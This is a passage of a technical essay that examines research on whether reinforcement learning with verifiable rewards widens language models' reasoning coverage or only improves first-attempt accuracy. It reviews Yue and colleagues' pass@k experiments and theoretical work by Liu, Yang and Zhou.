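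The lower setting probably explains only a small part of those gaps. On CursorBench, a coding benchmark, moving Grok 4.6 from "high" to "xhigh" effort raised its score only from 69.9% to 70.8%. More effort could help more on other tasks, but Grok 4.6 would need another 8.6 points on Terminal-Bench to match GPT-5.6 Sol.

The 88% in the title of Owen's article is the 88.4% that Artificial Analysis measured for Grok 4.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, an older version whose scores are not comparable with those on version 3.0. A reader who saw only the name "Terminal-Bench" could mistake the difference in scores for the effect of a better setting or more attempts.

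xAI's launch page also compared Grok 4.6 with other companies' models on ten benchmarks. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *The table was honest*, a blog post about that page, notes that competitors had the best score on seven of them. A footnote explained that their scores were "the best of self-reported or publicly available results".

On average, this policy favors competitors, because each published score contains some random error and the highest of several tends to overstate a model's true accuracy. The policy also means that figures in the same row can come from evaluations with different numbers of attempts, averaging methods and software. An effort label such as "high" or "max" does not remove these differences, because two laboratories can both run a model at "max" while one reports a single run and the other an average of many.

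## Do base models overtake RL-trained models when both get hundreds of attempts?

One evaluator can run an RL-trained model and its base model in the same way, which avoids most of the problems of comparing different companies' scores. In several such comparisons since 2024, the trained model did better with one attempt per problem, but the base model caught up or overtook it with hundreds. The base model finished 13 percentage points ahead in one comparison, the two were nearly level in others, and the trained model stayed slightly ahead in some experiments.

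### Earlier signs

In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek tested an instruction-tuned model on GSM8K and MATH before and after reinforcement learning. They found that training improved majority voting but not pass@k. This can happen when training makes the right answer the most common one on problems the model already solved in some of its attempts. They concluded that the training had made correct responses more likely without improving the model's underlying capabilities.

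Dang and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* that pass@k fell quickly and did not recover with reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues considered this study and DeepSeek's too narrow to settle the question. DeepSeek had tested only one model, which was already instruction-tuned, and Dang's result came from a Qwen model with only half a billion parameters on GSM8K.

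### The models and settings that Yue and colleagues compared

Yue and colleagues released the first version of their paper in April 2025. It was a runner-up for the best paper award at that year's NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. For the main experiments, they mostly took models that other teams had trained and released, and compared each with its starting model.

| Task | Base model | Trained version | Benchmarks |
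|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B; Qwen2.5 with 7B, 14B and 32B parameters | SimpleRL-Zoo | GSM8K, MATH500, Minerva, Olympiad, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 |
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Oat-Zero-7B | AIME 2024 |
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-32B | DAPO-32B | AIME 2024 |
| Programming | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M | CodeR1-Zero | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Programming | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | DeepCoder-14B | LiveCodeBench |
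| Visual mathematics | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Same model trained with the EasyR1 software | MathVista, MathVision |

The SimpleRL-Zoo models are the simplest test case. Their developers trained them with GRPO on the GSM8K and MATH training problems, and rewarded only correct final answers, not formatting.

Both models in each pair were sampled at a temperature of 0.6, with mathematics responses limited to 16,384 tokens. Each model got 128 attempts per problem on GSM8K, Minerva and MATH500 (500 problems from MATH), and 1,024 on the AIME and AMC contests. On Olympiad, the Qwen models got 128 attempts and the Llama models, whose base model was weaker, got 1,024.

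These numbers are also the largest values of k on each curve, so the estimates are noisiest exactly where the base models do best.

The choice of prompt also matters. Evaluators usually show a pretrained model a few worked examples so that it knows what an answer should look like. Yue and colleagues left these out and gave both models the prompt used in reinforcement learning, so that examples could not influence the base model's reasoning. Without examples, the base models often produced badly formatted or nonsensical responses, so part of the trained models' advantage at k = 1 may come from having learned to follow the prompt. The base models' results at large k are more impressive given this handicap.

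### Results for released models

In mathematics, the RL-trained models led at small k, but the base models' scores rose faster as k increased. The base models caught up somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts and then moved ahead on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics questions, the 32B base model solved about 9 percentage points more problems than its RL-trained version at k = 128.

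Oat-Zero and DAPO-32B were a harder test for base models because both RL-trained models do well on the AIME. RL training put them ahead of their base models by up to nearly 30 points with one attempt, but the base models overtook them within 1,024 attempts.

A model can guess an AIME answer by luck because the answers are whole numbers, so Yue and colleagues checked some of the reasoning by hand. A program almost never passes all its unit tests by luck, so lucky guesses are less likely to explain the programming results. CodeR1-Zero was trained for 832 steps on about 12,000 programming problems. On 279 LiveCodeBench problems published between August 2024 and January 2025, it followed the same pattern as the mathematics models. According to the paper's project page, its curve levelled off while the original model was still improving at 128 attempts.

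DeepCoder-14B also followed the pattern. Its base model had already learned to write long chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1, so the effect can also occur in models with earlier training in reasoning.

To test visual reasoning, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on geometry problems with diagrams. They removed multiple-choice questions from the two test sets because a model with hundreds of attempts would get nearly all of those right by guessing. The base model again solved more problems than the trained one at large k.

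### A controlled training run

The released models came from teams that used different data and software. To see how coverage changes during training, Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves. They took problems with answers a program can check from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics, and used 2,000 for training and 821 for testing. They also tested the model on MATH500, which has a different kind of problem. Each training step used 256 problems with eight attempts each, at a temperature of 1.0 and with no penalty for diverging from the base model.

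| Qwen2.5-7B | Training set, pass@1 | Training set, pass@256 | Test set, pass@1 | Test set, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| GRPO, step 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| GRPO, step 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| GRPO, step 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

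On the training problems, pass@1 more than quadrupled, while pass@256 fell slightly but steadily, by 2.9 points in total. It fell even though the model had attempted each problem about 460 times by step 450.

Stopping training at step 150 would have kept most of the test-set gain in pass@1 and avoided most of the loss in pass@256. In the first 150 steps, pass@1 on the test set rose by 14.9 points and pass@256 fell by 0.8. In the next 300 steps, pass@1 rose by 3.2 points and pass@256 fell by another 4.4. Over the same 300 steps, pass@1 on the training set rose by 16.4 points, so much of what the model learned late in training did not carry over to new problems.

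At k = 256, the trained model solved about six fewer test problems than the base model at step 150. That gap is significant under the sign test only if the trained model solved none that the base model missed. By step 450 the gap was about 42 problems, which would be significant even if the two models disagreed on 400 of the 821. Sampling noise could therefore explain the gap at step 150, but it is very unlikely to explain the gap at step 450. Results could also vary between training runs, but the tables don't show by how much.

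Training with 32 attempts per problem instead of eight gave a slightly higher pass@128, but the base model still overtook the trained one. The comparison is imperfect because Yue and colleagues had limited computing power and stopped the 32-attempt run after 220 steps, before pass@1 had levelled off. Adding a small penalty for drifting from the base model left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. This is surprising because a model that stays closer to its base model might be expected to keep more of its coverage.

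### Six algorithms and the sampling efficiency gap

Yue and colleagues repeated the training with five other algorithms. Most differ from GRPO mainly in how they compute the advantage. RLOO, for example, compares each attempt's reward with the average reward of the other attempts, and ReMax compares it with the reward of a greedy response.

Yue and colleagues compared the algorithms by their sampling efficiency gap, defined as the base model's pass@256 minus the trained model's pass@1. The gap would be zero if the trained model solved as many problems in one attempt, on average, as the base model solves in 256. The gaps in the table are calculated from the paper's reported scores.

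| Algorithm | Test set, pass@1 | Test set, pass@256 | Sampling efficiency gap, test set | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 58.9 points | 96.2% |
| GRPO | 25.1% | 68.3% | 44.0 points | 97.2% |
| PPO | 26.8% | 69.2% | 42.3 points | 97.2% |
| ReMax | 23.8% | 67.5% | 45.3 points | 96.6% |
| RLOO | 28.1% | 69.2% | 41.0 points | 97.4% |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0% | 69.7% | 41.1 points | 96.8% |
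| DAPO | 26.5% | 67.0% | 42.6 points | 96.4% |

On the test set, the algorithms closed only 14 to 18 points of a 59-point gap. Yue and colleagues concluded that existing methods are far from optimal and that the choice among them makes little difference. They report remaining gaps of 42.6 to 43.9 points, but their scores give a range of 41.0 to 45.3.

The paper's claim that the gap stays above 40 points across algorithms is true only of the test set. On the training set the gap falls to 35.8 points for DAPO, and on MATH500 it is between 20.6 and 22.7 points for all six algorithms. The size of the gap also depends on k. A base model's pass@1,024 is at least as high as its pass@256, so using pass@1,024 instead would make every algorithm look worse without any change in the trained models.

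In the right-hand column of the table, the trained model has a higher pass@256 than the base model in ten of the eighteen comparisons, which counts against the claim that base models do better at large k. On MATH500, all six trained models score above the base model, by one to six problems out of 500. On the Omni-MATH test set, three score above it and three below. On the training set, only Reinforce++ scores above it, with 67.7% against 67.2%.

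Most of these leads are far too small to show that training expanded coverage, but they don't fit the paper's summary that base models overtake trained ones "across all benchmarks and LLM families". That summary covers the released models, some of which had much more training. In the controlled runs, after the same amount of training as GRPO's first 150 steps, the base and trained models were usually nearly tied at k = 256. The base model might take the lead with more attempts, although it had only 19 problems left to solve on MATH500.

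### Which problems each model solved

Totals show only the net effect of training, so Yue and colleagues also looked at individual problems.

RL training raised Qwen2.5-7B's success rate on many Minerva problems from low values, such as 0.1 or 0.2, to nearly 1, which explains the rise in pass@1. It also increased the number of problems the model failed in all 128 attempts, which explains the fall in coverage at large k. These problems are not necessarily beyond the model's ability, because a model that fails 128 times in a row could still have a success rate of about 2%.

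Next, they listed the problems that each model solved at least once.

| Solved at least once by | AIME 2024, 1,024 attempts | MATH500, 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Both models | 19 problems (63.3%) | 462 problems (92.4%) |
| Base model only | 4 (13.3%) | 18 (3.6%) |
| Trained model only | 0 | 5 (1.0%) |
| Neither | 7 (23.3%) | 15 (3.0%) |

On AIME 2024, the base model solved every problem the trained model solved, plus four more. This is weak evidence that the base model covers more problems, because two equally good models can solve different problems by chance. If both have a success rate of 1 in 1,000 on some problem, there is a 46% chance that exactly one of them solves it when each gets 1,024 attempts. Under the sign test, if neither model were better, a four-to-zero split in either direction would have a probability of 12.5%. On MATH500, 18 problems were solved only by the base model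 and 5 only by the trained model. A split at least that uneven would have a probability of only about 1%, so this result is much stronger evidence that the base model covers more problems.

Yue and colleagues gave the base model 1,024 attempts at the five MATH500 problems that only the trained model had solved, and it solved them all. This weakens the most direct evidence against a strict limit. They do not describe giving the trained model as many attempts at the 18 problems it had missed. With eight times as many attempts, it might have solved some of those too.

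Yue and colleagues listed which of about fifty LiveCodeBench programming problems each model solved. The original model solved 23 and CodeR1-Zero, the trained model, solved 20. CodeR1-Zero missed four problems that the original solved, but it solved problem 430, which the original did not. Its solved problems are therefore nearly a subset of the original's, as Yue and colleagues say. Chance could easily explain both the one exception and the four-to-one split.

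A base model that fails to solve a problem in a limited number of attempts may still solve it with more. Nvidia reported that AceReason-Nemotron, a model it trained with reinforcement learning, solved four AIME 2024 problems that its base model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had failed to solve in 64 attempts. On the project page, Yue and colleagues replied that the base model solved three of them within 1,024 attempts and the fourth after 5,120.

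This reply shows that 64 attempts were too few to conclude that the base model could not solve the problems. But an evaluator could answer any new success by sampling from the base model until it solves the problem, so a fair test has to fix the number of attempts in advance. With k fixed at 1,024, the fourth problem would have counted as new.

### Were the trained models' responses already likely under the base model?

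The lists show which problems a base model can solve, but not whether it solves them in the same way as its trained version. To examine this, Yue and colleagues measured perplexity, which indicates how surprising a text is to a model. For a response of T tokens, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log P(token t | problem, earlier tokens))

A perplexity of 1 means the model would have predicted every token with certainty. A perplexity of 2 means each token was, on average, as uncertain as a coin toss.

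Qwen2.5-7B and its SimpleRL-Zoo version each generated 16 responses to each of two randomly chosen AIME 2024 problems. Under the base model, the perplexity of the trained model's responses fell in the lower part of the range for the base model's own responses. The trained model was therefore writing the kind of text that the base model was already likely to generate. In the controlled run, the perplexity of the trained model's responses fell further as training went on, based on 32 responses to each of ten problems.

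This is good evidence that training made the model favour the base model's more typical wording, at least on these problems. It is weaker evidence for the paper's conclusion that all the trained model's reasoning paths already exist in the base model. Perplexity is an average over all the tokens in a response, and most tokens in a mathematical solution are routine, so a response can have low perplexity even if it contains a step that the base model would almost never take. If a 500-token response contains one decisive step that the base model would choose only once in a million times, its perplexity is just 2.8% higher than if that step were certain, for example 1.23 instead of 1.20.

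Low perplexity also does not mean that the base model would produce a given response within a realistic number of attempts. A 500-token response with a perplexity of 1.2 has a probability of about 1 in 10^40. The base model might still solve the problem, since many differently worded responses could contain the same solution. Perplexity therefore cannot replace counting how often the base model gets the problem right.

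Yue and colleagues also tested whether the trained models lost coverage only because their responses had become less varied. Training usually lowers a model's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens. They raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's at a temperature of 0.6. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly at larger k but stayed below the base model's, so lower entropy cannot be the only cause of the lost coverage.

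### Distillation raised the whole curve

To check whether other kinds of further training also lower coverage at large k, Yue and colleagues compared four versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B: the base model, the instruction-tuned version, Oat-Zero (trained with reinforcement learning) and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (trained on DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought). The distilled model's pass@k was well above the base model's at every k they tested.

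The experiment shows that further training can raise coverage at large k and that pass@k can detect the increase. Yue and colleagues concluded that distillation teaches a model new ways of reasoning, while reinforcement learning only makes better use of the ones it already has.

The comparison is uneven, however. A distilled model learns from solutions by a much larger and stronger model, while a model in reinforcement learning is trained only on its own attempts and whether each was correct. The two methods would probably not extend a small model's coverage equally well. DeepSeek-R1 had also gone through reinforcement learning, so some of what the distilled model learned from it could have come from that training. The experiment cannot separate this from what DeepSeek's larger model learned in pretraining.

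### From measured coverage to a limit on reasoning

Yue and colleagues tested open models with up to 32 billion parameters, using 128 to 1,024 attempts per problem. They measured large gains in pass@1 from RL training but few or no gains in coverage, which fell in most of the released models. They concluded that a trained model's reasoning ability is "bounded" by its base model.

The conclusion goes further than the measurements in two ways. It treats the base model's coverage at a particular k as an upper limit, although some of the trained models slightly exceeded it. It also generalizes from particular training runs to the training method. The SimpleRL-Zoo models, for instance, were trained only on GSM8K and MATH, and the base model could already solve most of the MATH500 problems given enough attempts. Such problems give a model little opportunity to learn anything its base model could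 not do.

Yue and colleagues have narrowed their claims over time, though not consistently. An earlier version stated that "RLVR does not elicit fundamentally new reasoning patterns". The October 2025 version limits the claim to "current RLVR" and suggests that better exploration, longer training or repeated interaction with an environment might change the result.

On the project page, they deny having claimed that reinforcement learning cannot take a model beyond its base, and say that larger models and more training data could change the outcome. But they also write there that if the base model can't solve a problem, "the RL-trained model still can't either". At the number of attempts they used, the RL-trained model solved LiveCodeBench problem 430 and the base model didn't.

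Yue and colleagues are more cautious in the slides for their NeurIPS talk. They write that the gains "rarely expand" the reasoning boundary and that trained models do not surpass their base models at large k, which allows for ties. They compare language models with AlphaGo, the Go program that discovered a strategy by itself and used it on move 37 of a famous game, and conclude that open-source reinforcement learning "may not yet" have produced anything similar. But on the summary slide they describe the trained model as bounded by its base model.

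### Tests on larger models

The same comparison is harder to run on the strongest reasoning models. OpenAI has not released o1's base model. Qwen3-235B went through several kinds of training, so comparing its first and last versions would not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The NeurIPS slides list models with 72 billion parameters among those tested but give no scores for them.

Yue and colleagues found one suitable pair of models near the frontier of mid-2025. Mistral had trained Magistral Medium from Mistral Medium 3 using only reinforcement learning, and both were available through its paid service. With one attempt per problem, Magistral solved about seven more of the 30 problems on AIME 2024 than its base model did, and about eight more of the 30 on AIME 2025. Its lead shrank to little or nothing as the number of attempts grew.

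Yue and colleagues call this test preliminary and say it supports their conclusion. It supports the claim that most of the gain is in sampling efficiency. But the base model caught up with the RL-trained model without clearly overtaking it, so the test is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning reduces coverage in large models. Each exam also had only 30 problems, too few to detect a small change in coverage in either direction.

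The most informative comparison would be between DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3-Base, because R1-Zero's results were the main evidence that reinforcement learning alone could produce reasoning ability. Yue and colleagues wrote on their project page that they were working on this comparison, but by October 2025 they had concluded that it was impractical, because no public service offered R1-Zero and their own copy generated only about 50 tokens per second. At that speed, 1,024 attempts of 10,000 tokens at each of 30 AIME problems would take about 71 days.

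## Why can training that improves the first attempt reduce success over many?

In Yue and colleagues' controlled run, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) more than quadrupled pass@1 on the training problems but lowered pass@256 on the same problems by 2.9 percentage points. It is not obvious why pass@256 fell, since RLVR makes correct attempts more likely and wrong ones less likely.

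Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256 largely because the two metrics depend on different changes in a model's success rates. A language model also uses the same parameters for every problem, so an update that raises its success rate on one problem can lower it on another.

### How much a higher success rate is worth

For a problem with success rate p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The derivative with respect to p is

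k(1 − p)^(k − 1)

The marginal value of p is how much pass@k rises per unit of p when the increase is small. For k = 1 it equals 1 at every p, so a one-point gain in p raises pass@1 by the same amount on an easy problem as on a hard one. For k = 256 it is 256 on a problem the model never solves and drops below 1 once p exceeds about 2.2%.

| Success rate p | Marginal value for pass@1 | Marginal value for pass@256 | Pass@256 | Chance that 8 attempts all fail |
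|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 198 | 22.6% | 99.2% |
| 0.01 | 1 | 19.7 | 92.4% | 92.3% |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.0005 | ~100% | 66.3% |
| 0.125 | 1 | ~0 | ~100% | 34.4% |
| 0.5 | 1 | ~0 | ~100% | 0.4% |

In Yue and colleagues' run, GRPO learned from groups of eight attempts per problem. If one attempt in a group is correct and the true success rate, p, is 1 in 8, the chance of failing 256 times in a row is about 1 in 700 trillion, so further training on that problem cannot noticeably raise its pass@256. A single success is only a rough guide to p, since a problem with p = 0.01 also produces at least one correct attempt in about 8% of groups. But even that problem has a pass@256 of 92%.

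Most updates that raise pass@1 therefore add little to pass@256, and a small loss on another problem can outweigh that gain. For example, lowering p from 0.01 to 0 on one problem reduces its pass@256 by 0.92 but its pass@1 by only 0.01. RLVR maximises expected reward, which still rises if p increases by more than 0.01 on another problem.

### What the model learns from each group of attempts

RLVR is usually on-policy, meaning the training attempts come from the current version of the model. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) argue in *AGPO* that this favours correct solutions the model already writes often. If the model reaches the right answer by one method in 20% of attempts and by another in 1%, the common method receives positive updates twenty times as often. Losing the rarer method doesn't lower pass@k on that problem as long as the common one keeps working, but it can lower pass@k on other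 problems where only the rarer method works.

GRPO also gets no training signal from groups in which every attempt is wrong. With eight attempts per group, these make up 92% of groups when p = 0.01. GRPO partly compensates by giving rare successes more weight. A lone correct attempt has an advantage of about 2.65, while each correct attempt in a group with four successes has an advantage of 1.

All-wrong groups don't lower a problem's success rate either. While a problem produces only all-wrong groups, any change in its success rate must come from updates on other problems, which alter the same parameters. The clearest evidence is from Yue and colleagues' test problems. The model never trained on them, yet pass@256 fell by 5.2 points, more than on the training problems.

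In *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, Liu (2026) proves that, in an idealised setting, such losses occur only when problems share a policy. If each problem had its own policy and training followed the exact gradient, p would rise at a rate proportional to p(1 − p). It would rise slowly on very hard problems but never fall, so the trained model would match or beat the base model at every k. Actual training estimates the gradient from small groups of attempts, so p can fall temporarily even without sharing.

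### An example with two strategies

Suppose a model has two strategies for solving problems. Strategy A works only on 80% of the problems in a benchmark, where it succeeds half the time. Strategy B works only on the other 20%, where it succeeds one time in ten. The model can't tell the two types of problem apart, so it chooses A with the same probability on every problem, which is 0.70 before training.

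Across the whole benchmark, the average reward is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 for an attempt with A and 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 for an attempt with B. Training reinforces B when it succeeds, but it reinforces A far more often. Because the probabilities of choosing A and B must add up to 1, B becomes less likely as A becomes more likely.

| Probability of choosing A | Success rate on A's problems | Success rate on B's problems | Pass@1 | Pass@7 | Pass@256 | Pass@4,096 |
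|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 (base model) | 0.35 | 0.03 | 28.6% | 79.9% | ~100% | ~100% |
| 0.85 | 0.425 | 0.015 | 34.3% | 80.3% | 99.6% | ~100% |
| 0.99 | 0.495 | 0.001 | 39.6% | 79.5% | 84.5% | 99.7% |

Raising the probability of A from 0.70 to 0.99 increases pass@1 by 11 points but lowers pass@256 by about 15. The base model overtakes the trained one at k = 7. Nearly all of the loss at k = 256 comes from B's problems, where the success rate per attempt falls from 3% to 0.1%.

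The trained model can still use strategy B, but it rarely does, so its pass@256 is low. With 4,096 attempts, it again solves almost every problem.

Stopping at 0.85 achieves more than half of the gain in pass@1 and lowers pass@256 by only 0.4 points, because a success rate of 1.5% is still usually enough to produce at least one success in 256 attempts. Most of the loss in pass@256 comes at the end, when B's remaining probability becomes small compared with 1/k.

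### The no-free-lunch theorem

Liu generalises this kind of example to any number of strategies and problems. Write q_xj for the probability that strategy j solves problem x, and w_j for the probability that the model chooses strategy j. The success rate on problem x is then the sum of w_j × q_xj over all strategies. The fitness of a strategy, f_j, is its average success rate over all the problems. After an amount of training τ, the probabilities are

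w_j(τ) = w_j(0) × e^(τ f_j) / Σ_i w_i(0) × e^(τ f_i)

Liu calls this an exponential tilt. In the two-strategy example, the odds of choosing A over B grow by a factor of e^(0.38τ), where τ is an abstract measure of training that does not correspond to a number of steps. The probability of choosing A reaches 0.99 when τ is about 9.9.

The formula is exact for natural policy gradient, which is related to the algorithms that laboratories use but easier to analyze. GRPO stays very close to the formula in Liu's simulations, but Liu's version scales each strategy's average reward over all problems. The real algorithm scales rewards within the group of answers sampled for each problem, which gives extra weight to rare successes. It is therefore unclear how well the tilt describes an actual training run.

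Liu calls a shift in the probabilities of strategies a free lunch if it raises pass@1 without lowering the success rate on any problem. The central theorem is that no free lunch exists under "exclusive specialization", where every strategy is the only one that works on some of the problems. This is because raising the probability of one strategy must lower that of another, and the model then does worse on the problems that only the other one can solve.

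Real strategies probably overlap more than this, and Liu proves that a weaker condition is enough. Each strategy needs some problems on which it works well and all the others almost never work. Being the best strategy on some problem isn't enough. In Liu's counterexample, one specialist has success rates of 100%, 90% and 50% on three problems, another has 90%, 100% and 50%, and a generalist has 96%, 96% and 100%. Each strategy is the best on one problem, yet moving probability to the generalist, taken from the first and second specialists in a ratio of three to two, raises the average success rate without lowering the rate on any problem.

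Liu also gives an exact test for a free lunch. None exists if and only if every problem can be given a positive weight so that all strategies have the same weighted total of successes. In the two-strategy example, the totals are equal when each of B's problems counts 20 times as much as each of A's. Shifting between A and B then leaves the weighted total unchanged, so a gain on some problems always comes with a loss on others.

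A loss on some problem is not enough to make the pass@k curves cross. Liu adds a condition called "fine coverage", which requires the problems with the lowest success rate to depend entirely on strategies whose fitness is below the base model's pass@1. The tilt always lowers the probability of such strategies, so the lowest success rate in the benchmark falls. At large enough k, the problems with the lowest success rate account for nearly all remaining failures, so the base model must have the higher pass@k. Strategy B meets the condition because its fitness is 0.02 and the base model's pass@1 is 0.286.

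If a high-fitness strategy can also solve the hardest problems, training may never reduce their success rate, and the base model need not overtake the trained one. In Liu's simulations, the curves crossed in all 400 cases with fine coverage and in none of the 400 without it. The theorem therefore allows both outcomes, and which one occurs depends on facts about a model's strategies that nobody has measured. Even when the theorem guarantees a crossover, the crossover may require an impractical number of attempts.

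### What the theorem assumes

In the abstract, Liu draws a much broader conclusion: "Reinforcement cannot widen the reasoning frontier". But the theorem's model excludes the main ways reinforcement could widen it.

The theorem assumes that training changes only how often a model uses each strategy, while every q_xj stays fixed. It does not cover a model that becomes better at carrying out a strategy or learns a new one. Suppose that training raised the probability of choosing A from 0.70 to 0.90, and so lowered that of B from 0.30 to 0.10, but also raised B's success rate on its own problems from 0.1 to 0.5. The trained model would be ahead at every k, because its success rate per attempt would rise from 0.35 to 0.45 on A's problems and from 0.03 to 0.05 on B's.

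The theorem also assumes that the probabilities w_j are the same for every problem, so the model cannot learn which strategy suits which problem. A model that always picked the right strategy in the example would have success rates of 0.5 and 0.1. Its pass@1 would be 42%, better than the 40% from using A alone, and its pass@256 would be almost 100%. Language models do adapt their approach to the question, so the theorem applies only to the extent that this adaptation fails.

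Liu's lemma about separate policies describes the opposite extreme, in which training on one problem has no effect on any other. Real models lie between the two extremes. The theorem is best understood as explaining how a crossover can arise from a change in habits alone. It cannot show that RLVR never teaches a model anything new, because it assumes this.

### How many times can the curves cross?

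Some theoretical results make predictions about the shape of the curves without any reference to strategies. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, starts from the common idea that training turns a problem's old success rate p into a new one, q, according to a single response curve. A simple version is a straight line in log-odds:

log(q / (1 − q)) = β × log(p / (1 − p)) + γ

If β is greater than 1, training raises the success rate on problems easier than a break-even difficulty and lowers it on harder ones. With β = 2 and γ = 4.6, for example, a success rate of 10% rises to 55%, a rate of 1% stays the same, and a rate of 0.1% drops to 0.01%.

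Yang proves that the pass@k curves cross at most once if the response curve has a single break-even point and training doesn't move any problem across it. The base model overtakes the trained model when k is roughly one divided by the break-even success rate, which is on the order of 100 attempts if that rate is 1%. This estimate assumes that successes are rare, and the exact value also depends on how difficulty varies across the benchmark.

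A value of β above 1 also makes the last failures disappear more slowly as k grows. If the base model's share of unsolved problems falls as k^(−a), the trained model's falls only as k^(−a/β). Because the rates differ, the curves can cross.

Liu and Yang both prove a more general bound that needs no response curve. It depends on the share of problems whose success rate is at or below u, before and after training. The difference between these two shares may change sign as u goes from 0 to 1, and the pass@k curves can cross at most as many times as the sign changes. Liu presents the bound as one that Yang had left open, but the current version of Yang's paper also contains it.

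Liu adds that there can be only one crossover if training preserves the problems' order of difficulty, but preserving that order does not guarantee a single crossover. Suppose training changes the success rates on three problems from 1%, 10% and 60% to 2%, 5% and 70%, which keeps them in the same order. The trained model is ahead with one attempt (25.7% against 23.7%), behind with five (44.0% against 48.3%) and ahead again with 100 (95.4% against 87.8%), so there are two crossovers. Yang's requirement of a single break-even point rules this case out.

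The example also shows why a base model that leads at one value of k may not lead at higher values. Which model leads at very large k depends on how training changed success rates on the hardest problems, and a few hundred attempts are too few to measure this well.

### Rare successes that training seldom sees

In *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, Zhou (2026) asks why training would reduce success on the hardest problems a model can solve. Zhou treats the model's attempts at a problem as a mixture of two modes, or families of similar solutions, one correct and one incorrect. The success rate, w, is the share of attempts in the correct mode.

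Training on the exact expected reward, with a penalty for moving away from the base model, would raise w on every problem where w is above zero. Zhou therefore blames the small number of attempts. A group of size G contains no correct attempt with probability (1 − w)^G. With eight attempts, that probability is 98.4% at w = 0.002 and 43% at w = 0.1. A hard problem can produce many all-wrong groups in a row, while updates from easier problems keep making the model more confident in general. The correct mode may become too rare to recover before training has reinforced it.

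Zhou simplifies the end result to a threshold, above which the model commits to the correct mode and always succeeds, and below which it commits to the incorrect mode and always fails. The account predicts that losses should be concentrated on "boundary" problems, which the base model solves in roughly 0.2% to 10% of attempts, and that raising the temperature after training won't bring the lost solutions back.

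Zhou tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with three GRPO runs on Omni-MATH. Pass@1 on the test set rose from 10.2% to an average of 25.1%, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 68.3%. A drop was predicted, but this one, at 0.8 points, is barely larger than the standard deviation of 0.7 points between runs.

Two of the paper's numbers also conflict if they describe the same test. The paper reports that, of the problems the base model could solve, each run lost an average of 654 boundary problems but only 201 problems of all types, even though the total includes the boundary problems.

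On Omni-MATH and MATH500, Zhou's pass@1 and pass@256 scores for the base model and the first GRPO run also match Yue and colleagues' published scores to the first decimal place. Yue and colleagues' scores come from step 150 of their run, while Zhou reports 1,000 updates. Zhou describes all the results as direct measurements from completed runs and does not mention the match. Until someone explains it, the experiment should not count as an independent replication.

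This also affects Liu's paper, because its only evidence from real models is Zhou's scores. Liu notes that GRPO's lead on Omni-MATH shrinks from 14.9 points with one attempt to 3.0 with 64, and that GRPO trails by 0.8 points with 256. A single crossover is consistent with both the theory and most of the rival explanations.

### Equally hard problems respond differently

Any account based on a response curve, including Zhou's threshold, implies that two problems with the same success rate before training will have the same rate afterward, but Yang's measurements contradict this.

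The clearest case is a pair of AIME 2024 problems that a distilled Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters solved in 14 of 128 attempts each. Yang compared this model with ProRL-1.5B, which Nvidia made by training it further with an unusually long run of reinforcement learning. ProRL-1.5B solved one of the problems in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. Chance is not a plausible explanation, because it solved the first problem 53 times in one half of the attempts and 52 times in the other. In all 20 datasets that Yang examined, the results on equally hard problems differed too much for a single curve to fit them.

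This variation lowers pass@k even if the average success rate goes up. ProRL's average on the two problems was 41%, up from 11%. If its success rate had been 41% on each, the model would have been almost certain to solve both within 128 attempts. It solved only one, while the base model solved both.

The difference may depend partly on how a model's mistakes are distributed. Suppose the right answer starts at 10%, and training squares the probability of every answer and rescales the results to add up to 1. If all the mistakes lead to the same wrong answer, the right answer falls to 1.2%. If they are spread evenly over thirty wrong answers, it rises to 27%. Yang derives a general version of this effect for training that sharpens a model's distribution in addition to rewarding correct answers.

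The problems that ProRL stopped solving fit this explanation. Yang tested ProRL and another RL-trained model, DeepScaleR-1.5B, on 1,060 competition problems. Each failed in all 128 attempts on 33 problems that the base model had solved at least once. Just over half of the attempts at these problems ended in the same wrong answer, compared with 32% on similarly hard problems that the models could still solve. More than 99% of the attempts finished with a final answer, so the length limit does not explain the failures.

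Some problems could count as locked by chance. If ProRL still had a 1 in 128 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it would fail all 128 attempts 37% of the time. However, in an earlier test of ProRL with a shorter length limit, Yang sampled 4,352 attempts at each of 22 locked problems, and 13 remained unsolved. For nine of the locked problems, Yang also gave ProRL the beginning of a correct solution written by the base model. ProRL never reached the right answer when given the first 128 tokens, and reached it in only 17% of attempts when given the first 4,096.

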